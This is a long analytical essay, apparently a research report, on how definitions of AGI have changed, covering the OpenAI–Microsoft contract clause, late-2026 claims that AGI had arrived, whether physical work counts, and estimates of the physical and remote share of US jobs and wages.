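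A declaration still mattered under these terms, but less than before. According to OpenAI's announcement, the company would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, would last until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. These terms gave OpenAI reasons to want an early verdict and Microsoft reasons to want a late one. Microsoft had one small reason to prefer an early verdict, because until a declaration the agreement capped the computing power it could use to develop AGI from OpenAI's technology, though the caps were far above what the largest models then required.

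The panel never had to give a verdict. In February 2026, the companies said that "the contractual definition of AGI" was unchanged, without saying what it was. On 27 April, they announced an agreement in which payments no longer depended on that definition. Microsoft said OpenAI's revenue payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total limit. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison inferred from Microsoft's wording that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Brockman later confirmed that the term no longer triggered anything in the contract.

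Rivalry between cloud companies was probably a bigger reason for the change than any new idea about intelligence. In February, Amazon had announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and become the exclusive outside distributor of OpenAI's platform for AI agents. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company. Under the April agreement, OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud. Microsoft gained payments that would continue even if AGI were declared, and stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI.

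### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Four months later, at the briefing for Astra's launch on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He thought people would later date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and said "it might be about this model".

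Brockman did not name a test that Astra had passed to count as AGI, though he celebrated its score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark that day. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes The New Stack's account, in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that it was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". IT之家 reports that in a later interview he connected the "AGI era" with Astra's ability to work alone for long periods and to operate a computer. Both abilities are relevant, and autonomy is in the charter, but he didn't say how much of either was enough.

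*Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that Brockman was making a historical claim rather than reporting a measurement. The internet era began long before billions of people were online, and an AGI era might likewise begin with an incomplete system. This is a fair reading of Brockman's words, but it means they can't settle a forecast, because historians can date the start of an era wherever they like. Bauschard adds that the public evidence did not show Astra to be better than people at most economically valuable work, which is how OpenAI's charter defines AGI.

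Huang was blunter, writing on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and crediting Astra (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He gave no test for AGI in the post, but wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that another 400,000 were on the way. Roytburg notes that Huang had deleted an earlier version that put the number used for training at 300,000.

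Jensen Huang's September post was at least his second announcement of the year that AGI had arrived. In March, he had pointed to the popularity of OpenClaw, an AI agent, and said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. In August, he told investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, which is a strange claim because the G stands for "general". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* collects these remarks and links them to his GPU sales. Huang and OpenAI's chief scientist both knew a lot about Astra but drew very different conclusions from it. On the day of Huang's September post, the chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

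### Why the definitions changed

Commercial interest clearly explains the definition in the Microsoft contract, since somebody trying to understand intelligence would have no reason to measure it by investors' returns. It also seems to affect when executives use the term. Altman said earlier in 2026 that AGI was "not a super useful term", but Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the 'AGI Era' With Release of GPT-6 Astra* suggests that the company returned to the term once it had its own model to promote. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation above $1 trillion.

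But OpenAI never declared AGI while a declaration could still release it from obligations to Microsoft, even though it had a stronger financial reason to do so then. A declaration would have led to a legal fight or, from October 2025, a review by the panel. By September 2026, Brockman could make almost any claim about AGI without facing either. This history suggests that money influences when people make such claims and they make them more freely when nobody will check.

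Financial motives explain researchers' definitions less well. OpenAI published its charter more than a year before Microsoft invested. DeepMind's researchers put their own company's chatbot at the lowest level of general AI, where a marketing department would be unlikely to put it. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition isn't false just because its author profits from it, but that it deserves the caution people would give a safety standard written by the firm it regulates.

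Some of the changes look like progress in understanding. Before large language models, no machine had modest skill across a wide range of tasks, so there was little need to separate generality from skill. Once chatbots did, *Levels of AGI* gave generality and skill relative to people their own scales. Likewise, exams had measured little of a model's memory, so Hendrycks and colleagues had good reason to test it separately.

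Better understanding doesn't fully explain why the definitions changed. If it did, they should be converging by now, and they aren't. When Microsoft researchers wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence, Aguilera Briones observes, critics largely agreed with them about what the model could do. They disputed whether those abilities counted as general intelligence, and more experiments on GPT-4 would not have settled that.

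Even without greed or discovery, the definitions may have changed because their vagueness began to matter as AI improved. In 2018, AI could do so little paid work that it fell far short of the charter's definition whether "most" referred to workers or wages. For a system that can do engineers' work but not shop assistants', whether it qualifies as AGI could depend on which reading is used. On this view, OpenAI's critics and defenders may both be sincere when they accuse each other of moving the goalposts, because the charter never set an exact threshold.

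Not every target blurs like this; "beat the world chess champion" was as clear in 1996 as in 1960. But the explanation fits the charter well, and it fits the burst of new, more detailed definitions between 2023 and 2025, when systems were getting close enough for the details to matter. It doesn't explain why OpenAI's language became less specific over the same period, going from a sentence about work to "generally smarter" and then to no definition. Commercial convenience explains that better, though Altman may also have decided that no single threshold was worth defining.

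The blurring makes old forecasts harder to compare with new ones. Someone who gave a date for the charter's AGI in 2018 probably hadn't decided whether to count workers or wages, and didn't need to. If the same person gives an earlier date today, some of the change may come from having since chosen between them.

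## How physical work dropped out of the definition

OpenAI's charter leaves unclear whether "most economically valuable work" includes physical work such as laying bricks, and whether "most" refers to workers or wages. Many newer definitions exclude physical work. AI that can do every desk job will probably arrive before AI that can also lay bricks, so this change can move a forecast by years.

### Definitions that included bodies

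Gubrud's 1997 definition covered "industrial or military operations", and his examples in *Nanotechnology and International Security* include running a mine and piloting an aeroplane. But he wrote about replacing "human brains" rather than hands. He thought stories about robot soldiers had always lacked a general substitute for the brain, and that once computers supplied one, a war machine could run itself. His definition clearly applies to work in mines and factories, but it isn't clear whether a machine would have to do all of a miner's manual work to meet it.

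*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military". The omission may be accidental, but the remaining phrase, "any phase of operations", no longer suggests a factory.

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, was more explicit about manual work. In 2005, he proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample of 22 jobs, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, includes computer programmer, paralegal and proofreader, but also roofer's helper, dishwasher and home health aide. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all of those, and answered that "humans do all of those things". His 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial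 Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, still included the same list.

At least eight of the 22 jobs are mainly manual. An AI that could do the other 14 but none of those eight would score 64%. If someone removed the manual jobs from the list, the same AI would score 100%.

The coffee test comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's remark that no robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. A participant at a 2009 meeting of AGI researchers in Tennessee proposed turning the remark into a test, according to Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. The robot starts at a stranger's front door. It has to knock or ring, explain itself, find the kitchen and the equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It can ask questions but not get physical help. The proposer guessed that a ten-year-old could do this in most homes after a week's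 practice. Cheating would be difficult, because programming the movements for every kitchen and coffee maker in advance would cost far too much.

Adams, Arel and colleagues reported the results of that meeting in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). They adopted Nilsson's goal of automating most of the tasks people do for pay, and described the coffee test as a special case of his employment test. But they also described their aim as "the full breadth of cognitive and intellectual abilities", which sounds narrower. Most of their other proposed tests, such as working through a school reading curriculum, didn't need a robot. In some, researchers could "finesse" vision and fine motor control until the technology improved, even by having a person stand in for the machine.

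Physical work was not clearly part of the definition of AGI even early on. The people who popularized the term had often talked about cognitive tasks, and by 2012 they were treating physical abilities as something that could be addressed later.

### From silence to exclusion

OpenAI's charter does not mention physical work, but a plain reading of its AGI definition includes it, since people are paid for jobs such as bricklaying. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) suggested that OpenAI probably didn't mean to include robots, because the company had closed its robotics division in 2021.

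That's weak evidence, because a company can postpone part of a goal without abandoning it. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who led the division, explained at the time that robotics lacked the data to keep scaling up training as language models could, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI重新组建机器人团队 27个招聘岗位揭示全栈硬件战略* (2026), a Chinese technology article. OpenAI did return to robotics, and by 19 September 2026 its website listed 27 robotics jobs, up from 11 in May. In November it disbanded its robotics team again, according to Shao's *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (2026). If OpenAI's staffing determined what the charter meant, the definition of AGI would have changed three times since 2021 while the charter's text stayed the same.

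Morris and colleagues explicitly excluded physical work from their definition of AGI. One of their principles is to focus on "Cognitive and Metacognitive, but not Physical, Tasks", and their scale of general AI covers a "wide range of non-physical tasks". (Metacognitive tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.) They accepted that physical ability would make a system more general, but thought AGI shouldn't require it.

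They also wrote that by "cognitive" tasks they meant "non-physical" ones. In ordinary speech these aren't the same, since surgery is physical but also takes thought. The difference matters when somebody shortens the definition. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the principle as "Focus on Cognitive and Metacognitive Tasks", and a reader who saw only that could reasonably think surgery counted.

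Later definitions exclude physical work in several ways. METR limits its definition to "non-physical work", while TED-AI requires top-expert ability at "cognitive tasks". Amodei's "powerful AI" works through a computer like a remote employee, and some forecasters ask when AI could replace people in fully remote jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute applies the exclusion twice, first to occupations and then to the tasks within them, but doesn't specify how much lifting or handling a job can involve before it stops being "primarily non-physical".

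### The case for leaving bodies out

One argument is that robotics is a separate engineering problem. A robot can fail because its battery is flat or its fingers are too thick, which reveals little about the AI controlling it. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out motor skills and touch for this reason, since its purpose is to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". (Actuators are the motors and other parts that make a machine move.)

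The argument works for batteries but less well for skill. People with good hands take years to learn the violin, and most of what they learn is in the brain. Robots seem similar. *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (Parvez, 2026) reports Altman's view that a robot's "brain" is harder to create than its body.

DeepMind's researchers have since moved partway back toward including physical ability. Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg from the 2023 paper, list the ability to control "a body or robotic actuators" among the abilities they expect of a generally intelligent system. They don't yet cover touch and smell in detail, although they think both could be very useful to a machine that cooks. But motor control is only a small part of one of their ten faculties, and they haven't settled how to combine the scores, so a clumsy system might still do well.

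Morris and colleagues also pointed out that AI's physical abilities lagged behind its other abilities. This is a good reason to measure the two separately, since a delay in robotics would otherwise hide progress elsewhere. But it doesn't show that physical skill is irrelevant to general intelligence, and dropping physical tasks from the definition because AI does poorly at them would let more systems qualify without making them more capable.

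A stronger argument for leaving out physical work is that an AI without a body could do much of the research on AI, since people do most of it on computers. METR treats robots that can do virtually all physical tasks as a possible result of AGI, especially if AI systems speed up research on AI and robotics. On this view, forecasters should watch for AI that can do research, because capable robots may follow from it.

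AI could also become dangerous before robots work well. METR's list of severe risks includes cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of human control, none of which requires a robot. Making a biological weapon does require physical work, but a malicious person could do that work and might need only the instructions from an AI. A government that waited for a robot to pass the coffee test before preparing for these risks could be much too late.

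These last two arguments seem right to me as reasons to forecast non-physical AI.

 They don't require anyone to call it AGI, a name that many people will take to include the rest of human work.

### The case for keeping them in

Nilsson's reply to his colleagues is still the simplest objection. If "human-level" means being able to do what humans do, it includes washing dishes. Many researchers never gave up tests that include physical work. The cooking task that Marcus proposed with the computer scientist Ernest Davis extended the coffee test, and the AGI Society still included the coffee test and the employment test in its September 2026 list.

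The economy also depends on physical labour, however people measure its share. If AI could do every office job and nothing else, farms, building sites and hospital wards would still need people. That might surprise someone who had heard that AGI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

Researchers who work on robots now use separate names for what the newer definitions leave out. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, set out five levels of progress for robots, modelled partly on the levels used for self-driving cars. *Physical AI* (2026) calls its ultimate goal "Physical AGI", which would have to work across different tasks, places and bodies, and learn what it lacked without being redesigned. The need for the word "physical" suggests that "AGI" alone no longer implies a body, much as people needed the phrase "acoustic guitar" only once electric guitars became common.

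### A nurse, an electrician and a scientist

People often treat "physical", "can't be done remotely" and "needs a robot" as the same category. The first two describe how a person does a task today, while the third describes what a machine would need in order to do it. Here "robot" means a machine with general-purpose arms or legs, not a sensor or fixed equipment.

| Task | Physical for a person? | Does the person have to be there? | Would a machine need a robot? |
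|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse puts in a drip | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse takes a pulse | Yes | Yes | No, a clip-on sensor is enough |
| Nurse tells a family that a patient has died | No | Usually | No, but few families would want a screen |
| Electrician rewires an old house | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electrician works out why a circuit keeps failing | Partly | Not always, a video call may do | Not always |
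| Scientist plans an experiment | No | No | No |
| Scientist fills hundreds of sample tubes | Yes | Yes | No, a fixed machine can do it |

The wording of a definition determines which of these tasks an AI has to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers nursing only if it is "primarily non-physical". Otherwise the whole occupation is excluded, including the conversation with the family. If nursing does count, AI has to outperform nurses at most of the talking, planning and record-keeping, but still doesn't have to put in a drip. A threshold based on remote jobs would exclude the nurse on the ward but include one who gives advice by phone, even if they had the same training.

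The electrician's job probably counts as physical, so the definition excludes fault-finding, which AI may already do well. The scientist's job probably counts as non-physical, so an AI could outperform scientists under the definition without being able to fill a test tube. This might hardly matter in a laboratory full of automated equipment, but in an ordinary one somebody would still have to do the experiments.

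The line between physical and non-physical tasks also doesn't separate hard ones from easy ones. In an earlier OECD study described by Kalamova, experts rated how well AI and robots would perform tasks taken from real occupations. They rated intricate manual work, handling parts of the human body, and leading conversations with patients as difficult. The ratings predate today's models, but they show that the nursing tasks hardest for a machine may include both physical and non-physical ones.

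### Robots in late 2026

General-purpose language models can now control robots, at least in simulation. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an Nvidia study in which an agent running GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on a simulated test of handling objects. Specialised robotics models scored 51.0% on the same leaderboard.

These results weaken the argument that robotics is a separate problem. They also help explain why OpenAI disbanded its robotics team in November 2026. It had come to see robots as one more use for its general models, so it moved the researchers to other groups. This closure therefore meant nearly the opposite of the one in 2021.

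Controlling robotic hands remains a serious difficulty. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 did well on coarse movements but succeeded only about 10% of the time on a puzzle task that required precise contact and force control. O'Shei adds that good results in simulation often don't carry over to real use, and that a model in a distant data centre may respond too slowly, or lose its connection, while a robot is moving. One solution is for the large model to plan while a faster system on the robot controls the motors. Huxiu infers from OpenAI's job advertisements that the company was planning to do this.

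### How long the exclusion will matter

Excluding physical work matters as long as AI is much better at office work than manual work. If general models keep improving at controlling robots, that gap could close sooner than Morris and colleagues had reason to expect in 2023. A laboratory's system might then meet definitions that include physical work within a few years of meeting those that exclude it.

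If a threshold depends on price or widespread use, the delay between AI meeting it for cognitive work and meeting it for physical work will probably be longer. A company can copy software onto thousands of computers in a day, but each robot needs its own motors, gears and sensors, and somebody has to maintain it. AI might help design the robots and run the factories, but the first factories would still take time to build.

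The gap between forecasts for office work and forecasts for all work could also grow before it shrinks. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to do all office work by 2032 and all work by 2040, a gap of eight years. New evidence about software might move the first date to 2029 without changing the second, because robots still have to be built and tested. The gap would then be eleven years, and the forecaster's choice of which milestone to call AGI would matter more.

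## How much work is physical, and why the answer varies

Limiting AGI to non-physical work excludes part of the economy. The size of that part determines whether an AI without a body could meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". Researchers usually estimate the physical share of work by combining two American datasets, and reasonable choices about how to do this can put the estimate above or below half.

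### Joining tasks to wages

The US Department of Labor sponsors O\*NET, a database that describes what people do at work. The February 2026 version covers 923 occupations and 18,796 pairings of an occupation with a task. Much of the information comes from surveys. *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018), a document on the survey methods, explains that the organisers sample workplaces and then workers within them.

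Researchers get headcounts and pay from a survey of employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports 155.5 million US jobs in May 2025, with a mean annual wage of $69,770, which comes to about $10.8 trillion in total wages.

O\*NET and the wage survey use the same system of occupation codes, but O\*NET splits some codes into specialties. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026), a study of AI and unpleasant working conditions, gave each specialty equal weight because nobody had headcounts for them. If 900 people under one code worked on hospital wards and 100 worked in offices, this method would count them as 500 and 500. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, pooled the specialties' task lists instead. Combining the datasets also leaves out some workers. Yu's main sample covers 92% of the jobs in the wage survey,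 while Tomlinson and colleagues kept nearly 99%.

The two datasets can also be years apart. Yu matched O\*NET's August 2026 release to wages from May 2021. Even a single release mixes old and new data. According to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the August release had fresh data from workers and experts for 208 of the 912 occupations that have such data. Repeating an old calculation on a new release may therefore give a different result because a task list changed, even if AI has not changed.

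A harder problem is that employers pay for jobs, not separate tasks, so a researcher has to divide up a nurse's salary to find how much of it pays for physical work. O\*NET records how often people do a task but not how long it takes. Tomlinson and colleagues converted "daily" into 260 times a year and "hourly or more" into 2,080. On that count, glancing at a monitor every hour is eight times as common as a daily two-hour ward round, even though the round takes up far more of the day.

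### Jobs that people could do at home

The best-known estimate comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), written in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know how many Americans could keep working from home. O\*NET had no direct measure of remote work, so they looked for signs that a job had to be done outside the home.

Dingel and Neiman chose fifteen conditions from two O\*NET surveys. Some describe the working environment, such as spending most of the time walking or running, wearing protective equipment, or meeting violent people every week. Others describe activities that workers rate as very important, such as handling objects, operating vehicles, or dealing directly with the public. If an occupation met even one condition, they classified the whole occupation as impossible to do entirely at home. They then used 2018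 employment figures to count the jobs in the remaining occupations.

The result was 37% of US jobs. Those jobs accounted for 46% of wages, assuming people in every occupation work the same number of hours. The wage share is higher because these jobs pay roughly 45% more on average than other jobs, if both percentages are right.

A May 2020 survey gives the estimate some support: 35% of American respondents were working entirely from home. But Dingel and Neiman describe their 37% as an upper bound, because their conditions exclude only jobs with the clearest obstacles to remote work. They also classified nearly all of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which teachers did during school closures, but with obvious drawbacks. Without teachers, the share of jobs that can be done from home falls to 31%.

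Some occupations are classified oddly. Childcare workers, couriers and ushers met none of the fifteen conditions, so they count as able to work from home, while travel agents, fundraisers and telephone operators do not. When Dingel and Neiman rated occupations using their own judgment, they reversed all of these results. They agreed with each other about 85% of the time.

Occupations with 8.6% of jobs and 6.3% of wages are ruled out as home-compatible only because of one survey question, about dealing directly with the public. That's a doubtful sign of physical work, since people can deal with the public by phone. Dropping the question would raise the home-compatible share of jobs from 37% to about 46%, and the share of America's wages from 46% to about 52%, a majority.

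An occupation's average also hides differences between employers. Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Remote Work across Jobs, Companies, and Space*, used a language model to find offers of remote work in more than 500 million job advertisements from five countries. In the US in 2024, the share of advertisements offering at least one remote day a week ranged from 0 to 57% among occupations that Dingel and Neiman had called unsuitable for home working, and from 0.1% to 58% among the suitable ones. The averages were 4% and 16%, so the classification has some predictive value. These figures show that remote work depends on how employers organise a job as well as on what the job requires. They don't show that the 37% is wrong, because many advertisements don't mention remote work, and working at home one day a week is much easier than doing the whole job there.

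### Counting tasks instead

A researcher at Epoch AI repeated the exercise with tasks, using GPT-4o to label every task in O\*NET by whether someone could do it entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. About 34% of tasks qualified.

The 34% figure is a share of tasks, so it isn't directly comparable to Dingel and Neiman's 37%, which is a share of jobs. Epoch AI's researcher found that the five most important tasks were all remote in only about 13% of occupations, and the top three were all remote in 18%. If remote tasks were scattered at random, fewer than one occupation in 200 would have five out of five (0.34⁵ ≈ 0.0045). Remote tasks therefore cluster in certain occupations, although most occupations contain a mixture.

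The researcher suspects that the pandemic explains the gap between 13% and 37%, because people temporarily accepted remote versions of services they would normally want in person. The rules for classifying occupations probably explain a good deal of it too. Dingel and Neiman counted an occupation as remote unless they found strong evidence against it, while the top-five count excludes an occupation if even one task must be done in person.

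The researcher checked GPT-4o's labels only lightly, reading a small random selection and finding them accurate. A bigger weakness is that 34% is a share of database entries, so a task done by millions of shop workers counts the same as one done by a few hundred specialists. Epoch AI nevertheless uses 34% as the share of all work in a model of how much the economy would grow if AI automated remote work.

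Other researchers divide the same tasks differently. *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2025) uses a language model to label each task "physical" if it involves bodily movement and exertion, or "mental" if it involves thinking and problem-solving. The instructions give building a wooden chair as an example of a physical task, but a carpenter also has to work out how the joints will fit, which a single label can't record. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on paid work, measures the share of an occupation's tasks that are digital. Teaching a class of six-year-olds could be mental under the first rule, non-digital under the second and impossible to do remotely under a third.

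### Exposure to AI

Economists often measure an occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how much AI could help with its tasks. Under the usual rule, which Eloundou and colleagues introduced in 2023, a task counts as exposed if AI could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality. Mostly physical tasks generally don't meet this rule.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) applied an updated version of this rule with seven AI models. The models received recent news and research about AI, and information about each occupation's working conditions. A task scored 1 if a general-purpose AI system could by itself halve the time the task takes, ½ if that would require extra software, deeper integration or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the estimated time workers spend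 on each task.

Suppose an analyst spends half the week on tasks that score 1, a quarter on tasks that score ½ because they need extra software, and a quarter on tasks that score 0. The occupation's score is 0.5 + 0.125, or 0.625. Mouchel and colleagues report how many people work in occupations that score above 0.5, so the analyst counts as exposed. If tasks that need extra software scored 0, the occupation's score would be exactly 0.5 and the analyst would not count.

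After adjusting the scores to fit records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, Mouchel and colleagues found 30.1 million American workers, or 23.0%, in exposed occupations. The 2023 scores give 36.2 million, or 27.7%. Both figures depend heavily on giving half credit to tasks that need extra software or vision. With the same task judgments, the 2023 scores put 5.5 million workers (about 4% of those covered) in exposed occupations if these tasks get no credit and 74.1 million (about 57%) if they get full credit.

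Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data could settle how much credit to give software that nobody has built yet, and they seem right. Such software is very relevant to planning for the next five years, but irrelevant to which jobs AI can speed up today. Their own index is less sensitive to this choice, ranging from 8.6 million to 45.0 million workers. But removing the background information and the adjustment to Claude's usage raises the share of workers that the same seven models place in exposed occupations from 23.0% to 52.8%.

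The index also gives essentially no exposure to 304 of the 1,288 tasks in its calibration data for which people were demonstrably using Claude. Most of these tasks include some drafting or paperwork but are mainly something else, so AI can help without halving the time they take. The adjustment also favours occupations whose workers already use Claude. The seven models are fairly small, but they are used to rate what much stronger systems can do.

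The estimate also depends on how finely tasks are divided. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) had three models score 19,281 O\*NET tasks twice, once whole and once by subtask. Claude Haiku 4.5's average exposure score was 32.6 for whole tasks and 47.1 for subtasks, while GPT-5.6-luna's rose only from 38.9 to 40.9. The two methods ranked tasks in a similar order, so the scores are more reliable for comparing the exposure of two tasks than for deciding whether AI can help with half of all work.

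The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, do not give a total. They combine five earlier measures and sort occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure relative to other occupations, so an occupation's group can't show how much of its work AI could do. The Bureau also warns that its theoretical measures assume AI no better than that of mid-2023, and that all five sources treat tasks as independent. In practice, a worker may be unable to start one task until another is finished.

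Exposure is also much easier to achieve than AGI as the charter defines it. Writing a report that takes an hour counts as exposed if AI cuts the time to half an hour, even if the remaining half hour needs an expert. So 23% exposure doesn't mean that AI is 23% of the way to AGI.

### Three occupations, several answers

The example below shows how the choice of weights can change the answer. The headcounts and wages are rounded from the Bureau's May 2025 figures. The physical shares are invented, and the example assumes each occupation has 20 tasks that take equal time.

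| Occupation | Jobs | Mean wage | Total wages | Physical tasks (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1.7 million | $148,100 | $252 billion | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Registered nurses | 3.4 million | $101,420 | $345 billion | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Fast food and counter workers | 3.9 million | $32,150 | $125 billion | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Total | 9.0 million | | $722 billion | |

Most work is non-physical, whether measured by jobs or by wages. Counting jobs requires classifying each occupation as entirely physical or entirely non-physical. Developers and nurses do mostly non-physical tasks, so 5.1 million of the 9.0 million jobs, or 57%, count as non-physical. Those jobs account for $597 billion of the $722 billion in wages, or 83%.

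Counting by task means weighting each job by the share of its tasks that are non-physical. All of the developers' work counts (1.7 million jobs), along with 60% of the nurses' (2.04 million) and 15% of the fast food workers' (0.585 million). The total is equivalent to about 4.3 million of the 9.0 million jobs, or 48%, so most work is physical by this measure. Without weighting by the number of workers, 35 of the 60 tasks on the list, or 58%, are non-physical.

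Classifying whole occupations can turn a small disagreement about nursing into a very large one about the economy, because the nurses are close to the dividing line. If 12 of their 20 tasks were physical instead of 8, nursing would become a physical occupation. The non-physical share would then drop from 57% to 19% of jobs and from 83% to 35% of wages, while the non-physical share of tasks, weighted by workers, would fall by only about eight points.

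### From 46% to 100%

Suppose a company builds an AI that outperforms people in every job that Dingel and Neiman think can be done at home, and in no others. Those jobs make up 37% of American jobs and account for 46% of wages, so the AI falls short of the charter's threshold whether "most economically valuable work" means more than half of jobs or more than half of wages.

Now suppose a forecaster limits the definition of AGI to work that people can do remotely. The same AI does 100% of that work. It goes from failing to a perfect score without any improvement, because the definition now excludes the jobs it can't do.

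That example assumes the missing four points of wages must come from physical work, but they may not. Jobs that people can't do at home still include non-physical work, such as a nurse's record-keeping and an electrician's fault-finding. Tomlinson and colleagues found that most occupations include some work with information.

Even a small amount of this work would change the answer. Jobs that people can't do at home pay the other 54% of wages. If non-physical tasks account for about 7.4% of those wages, they add four percentage points (0.074 × 54 ≈ 4) and bring the total to half. The true share is probably higher, since nurses and site supervisors, for example, spend much of their day communicating. An AI without a body might therefore meet the charter's threshold by wages, as long as parts of jobs count. Reaching half by jobs would be harder, because non-physical tasks would have to make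 up about 21% of the work in jobs that people can't do at home (13 ÷ 63).

The 46% includes the wages of childcare workers and primary school teachers, whose work is partly physical. Dividing a salary between tasks is also rather artificial. A hospital pays a nurse to both write the notes and put in the drip, and it probably wouldn't pay 60% of the salary to somebody who could do only 60% of the tasks.

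### Work that the figures leave out

The Bureau's wage survey covers employees but leaves out self-employed people, household workers, unpaid family workers and most of farming. For example, it includes a nanny who works for a nursery but not one who works for a family. The missing household and farm workers mostly do physical jobs, so including them would probably raise the physical share. Adding self-employed people could raise or lower it, since they include both plumbers and novelists. The survey also leaves out unpaid care for children or elderly relatives.

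Physical work is also more common in poorer countries. Dingel and Neiman applied their American classification to employment figures from 85 other countries. Fewer than 25% of jobs in Mexico and Turkey could be done at home, compared with more than 40% in Sweden and the UK. The US share rose from 37% to 41% when they used the International Labour Organization's employment data, because those data weight occupations differently.

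American job descriptions may not fit other countries well. Dingel and Neiman compare their results with those of Saltiel, who used surveys of workers in ten developing economies and found that between 5% and 23% of jobs could be done at home. Saltiel estimated about 5% for Ghana and about 9% for Laos, while Dingel and Neiman estimated 14% and 21%. Small family farms also complicate the estimates, because a farmer who lives on the farm already works at home. Counting such farms as home working substantially raises the share of jobs that can be done at home in some poor countries, even though farm work is very physical.

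The charter refers to "humans", not Americans, so a worldwide measure would fit it better. But the choice between weighting by jobs and weighting by wages would then matter even more to whether most work counts as physical. Weighting by wages counts one American on the mean wage of $69,770 as much as ten people elsewhere who earn $6,977 each, while weighting by jobs counts those ten people ten times as much as the American.

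Finally, a wage isn't the same as the value of the work. The Bureau's wage figures leave out overtime and most benefits, so they don't even capture everything employers pay. Wages also depend on how many people can do a job, which helps explain why work as useful as refuse collection pays modestly. And all of these figures come from an economy in which people still do the work, while automation would change prices and wages.

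## Why the value of work changes as machines do it

When a machine starts doing a task cheaply, the price of the task usually falls. AI could therefore take over more and more work while that work makes up a shrinking share of the economy. The threshold in OpenAI's charter, "most economically valuable work", would then become harder to meet even if its wording stayed the same.

### Cloth and haircuts

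Suppose everyone in a town is a weaver or a barber and earns $20 an hour. A weaver makes one metre of cloth an hour and a barber gives two haircuts, so cloth costs $20 a metre and a haircut costs $10. Then a new loom lets each weaver make ten metres an hour. Weavers' pay rises to $40 an hour, but a metre of cloth costs only $4, ignoring the cost of the loom.

The barbers haven't become any faster. But if they still earned $20 they would leave to become weavers, so their customers have to pay them $40 too, and the price of a haircut rises to $20. The townspeople would need to buy five times as much cloth to keep spending the same amount on it. If they buy less than that, weaving's share of the town's economy shrinks and hairdressing's share grows.

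Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. The name makes it sound worse than it is, because an hour's pay in the town now buys ten metres of cloth instead of one and still buys two haircuts.

### American farming

Something similar happened to American farming. Dimitri, Effland and Conklin (2005), in *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*, compiled these figures for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA):

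| Year | Farming's share of the workforce | Farming's share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 41% | – |
| 1930 | 21.5% | 7.7% |
| 1945 | 16% | 6.8% |
| 1970 | 4% | 2.3% |
| 2000–02 | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Pardey and Alston (2021) find in *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box* that farming's share of GDP fell from 17.4% in 1910 to 0.8% in 2018.

Farms produced far more food over this period. They had 21.6 million work animals in 1900, but by 1960 they had 3 million horses and mules and 4.7 million tractors. According to USDA's *Agricultural Productivity in the United States*, farm output roughly tripled between 1948 and 2023 while labour fell by 76%. Each unit of output therefore took about 92% less labour, thanks to machines, chemicals and better crops.

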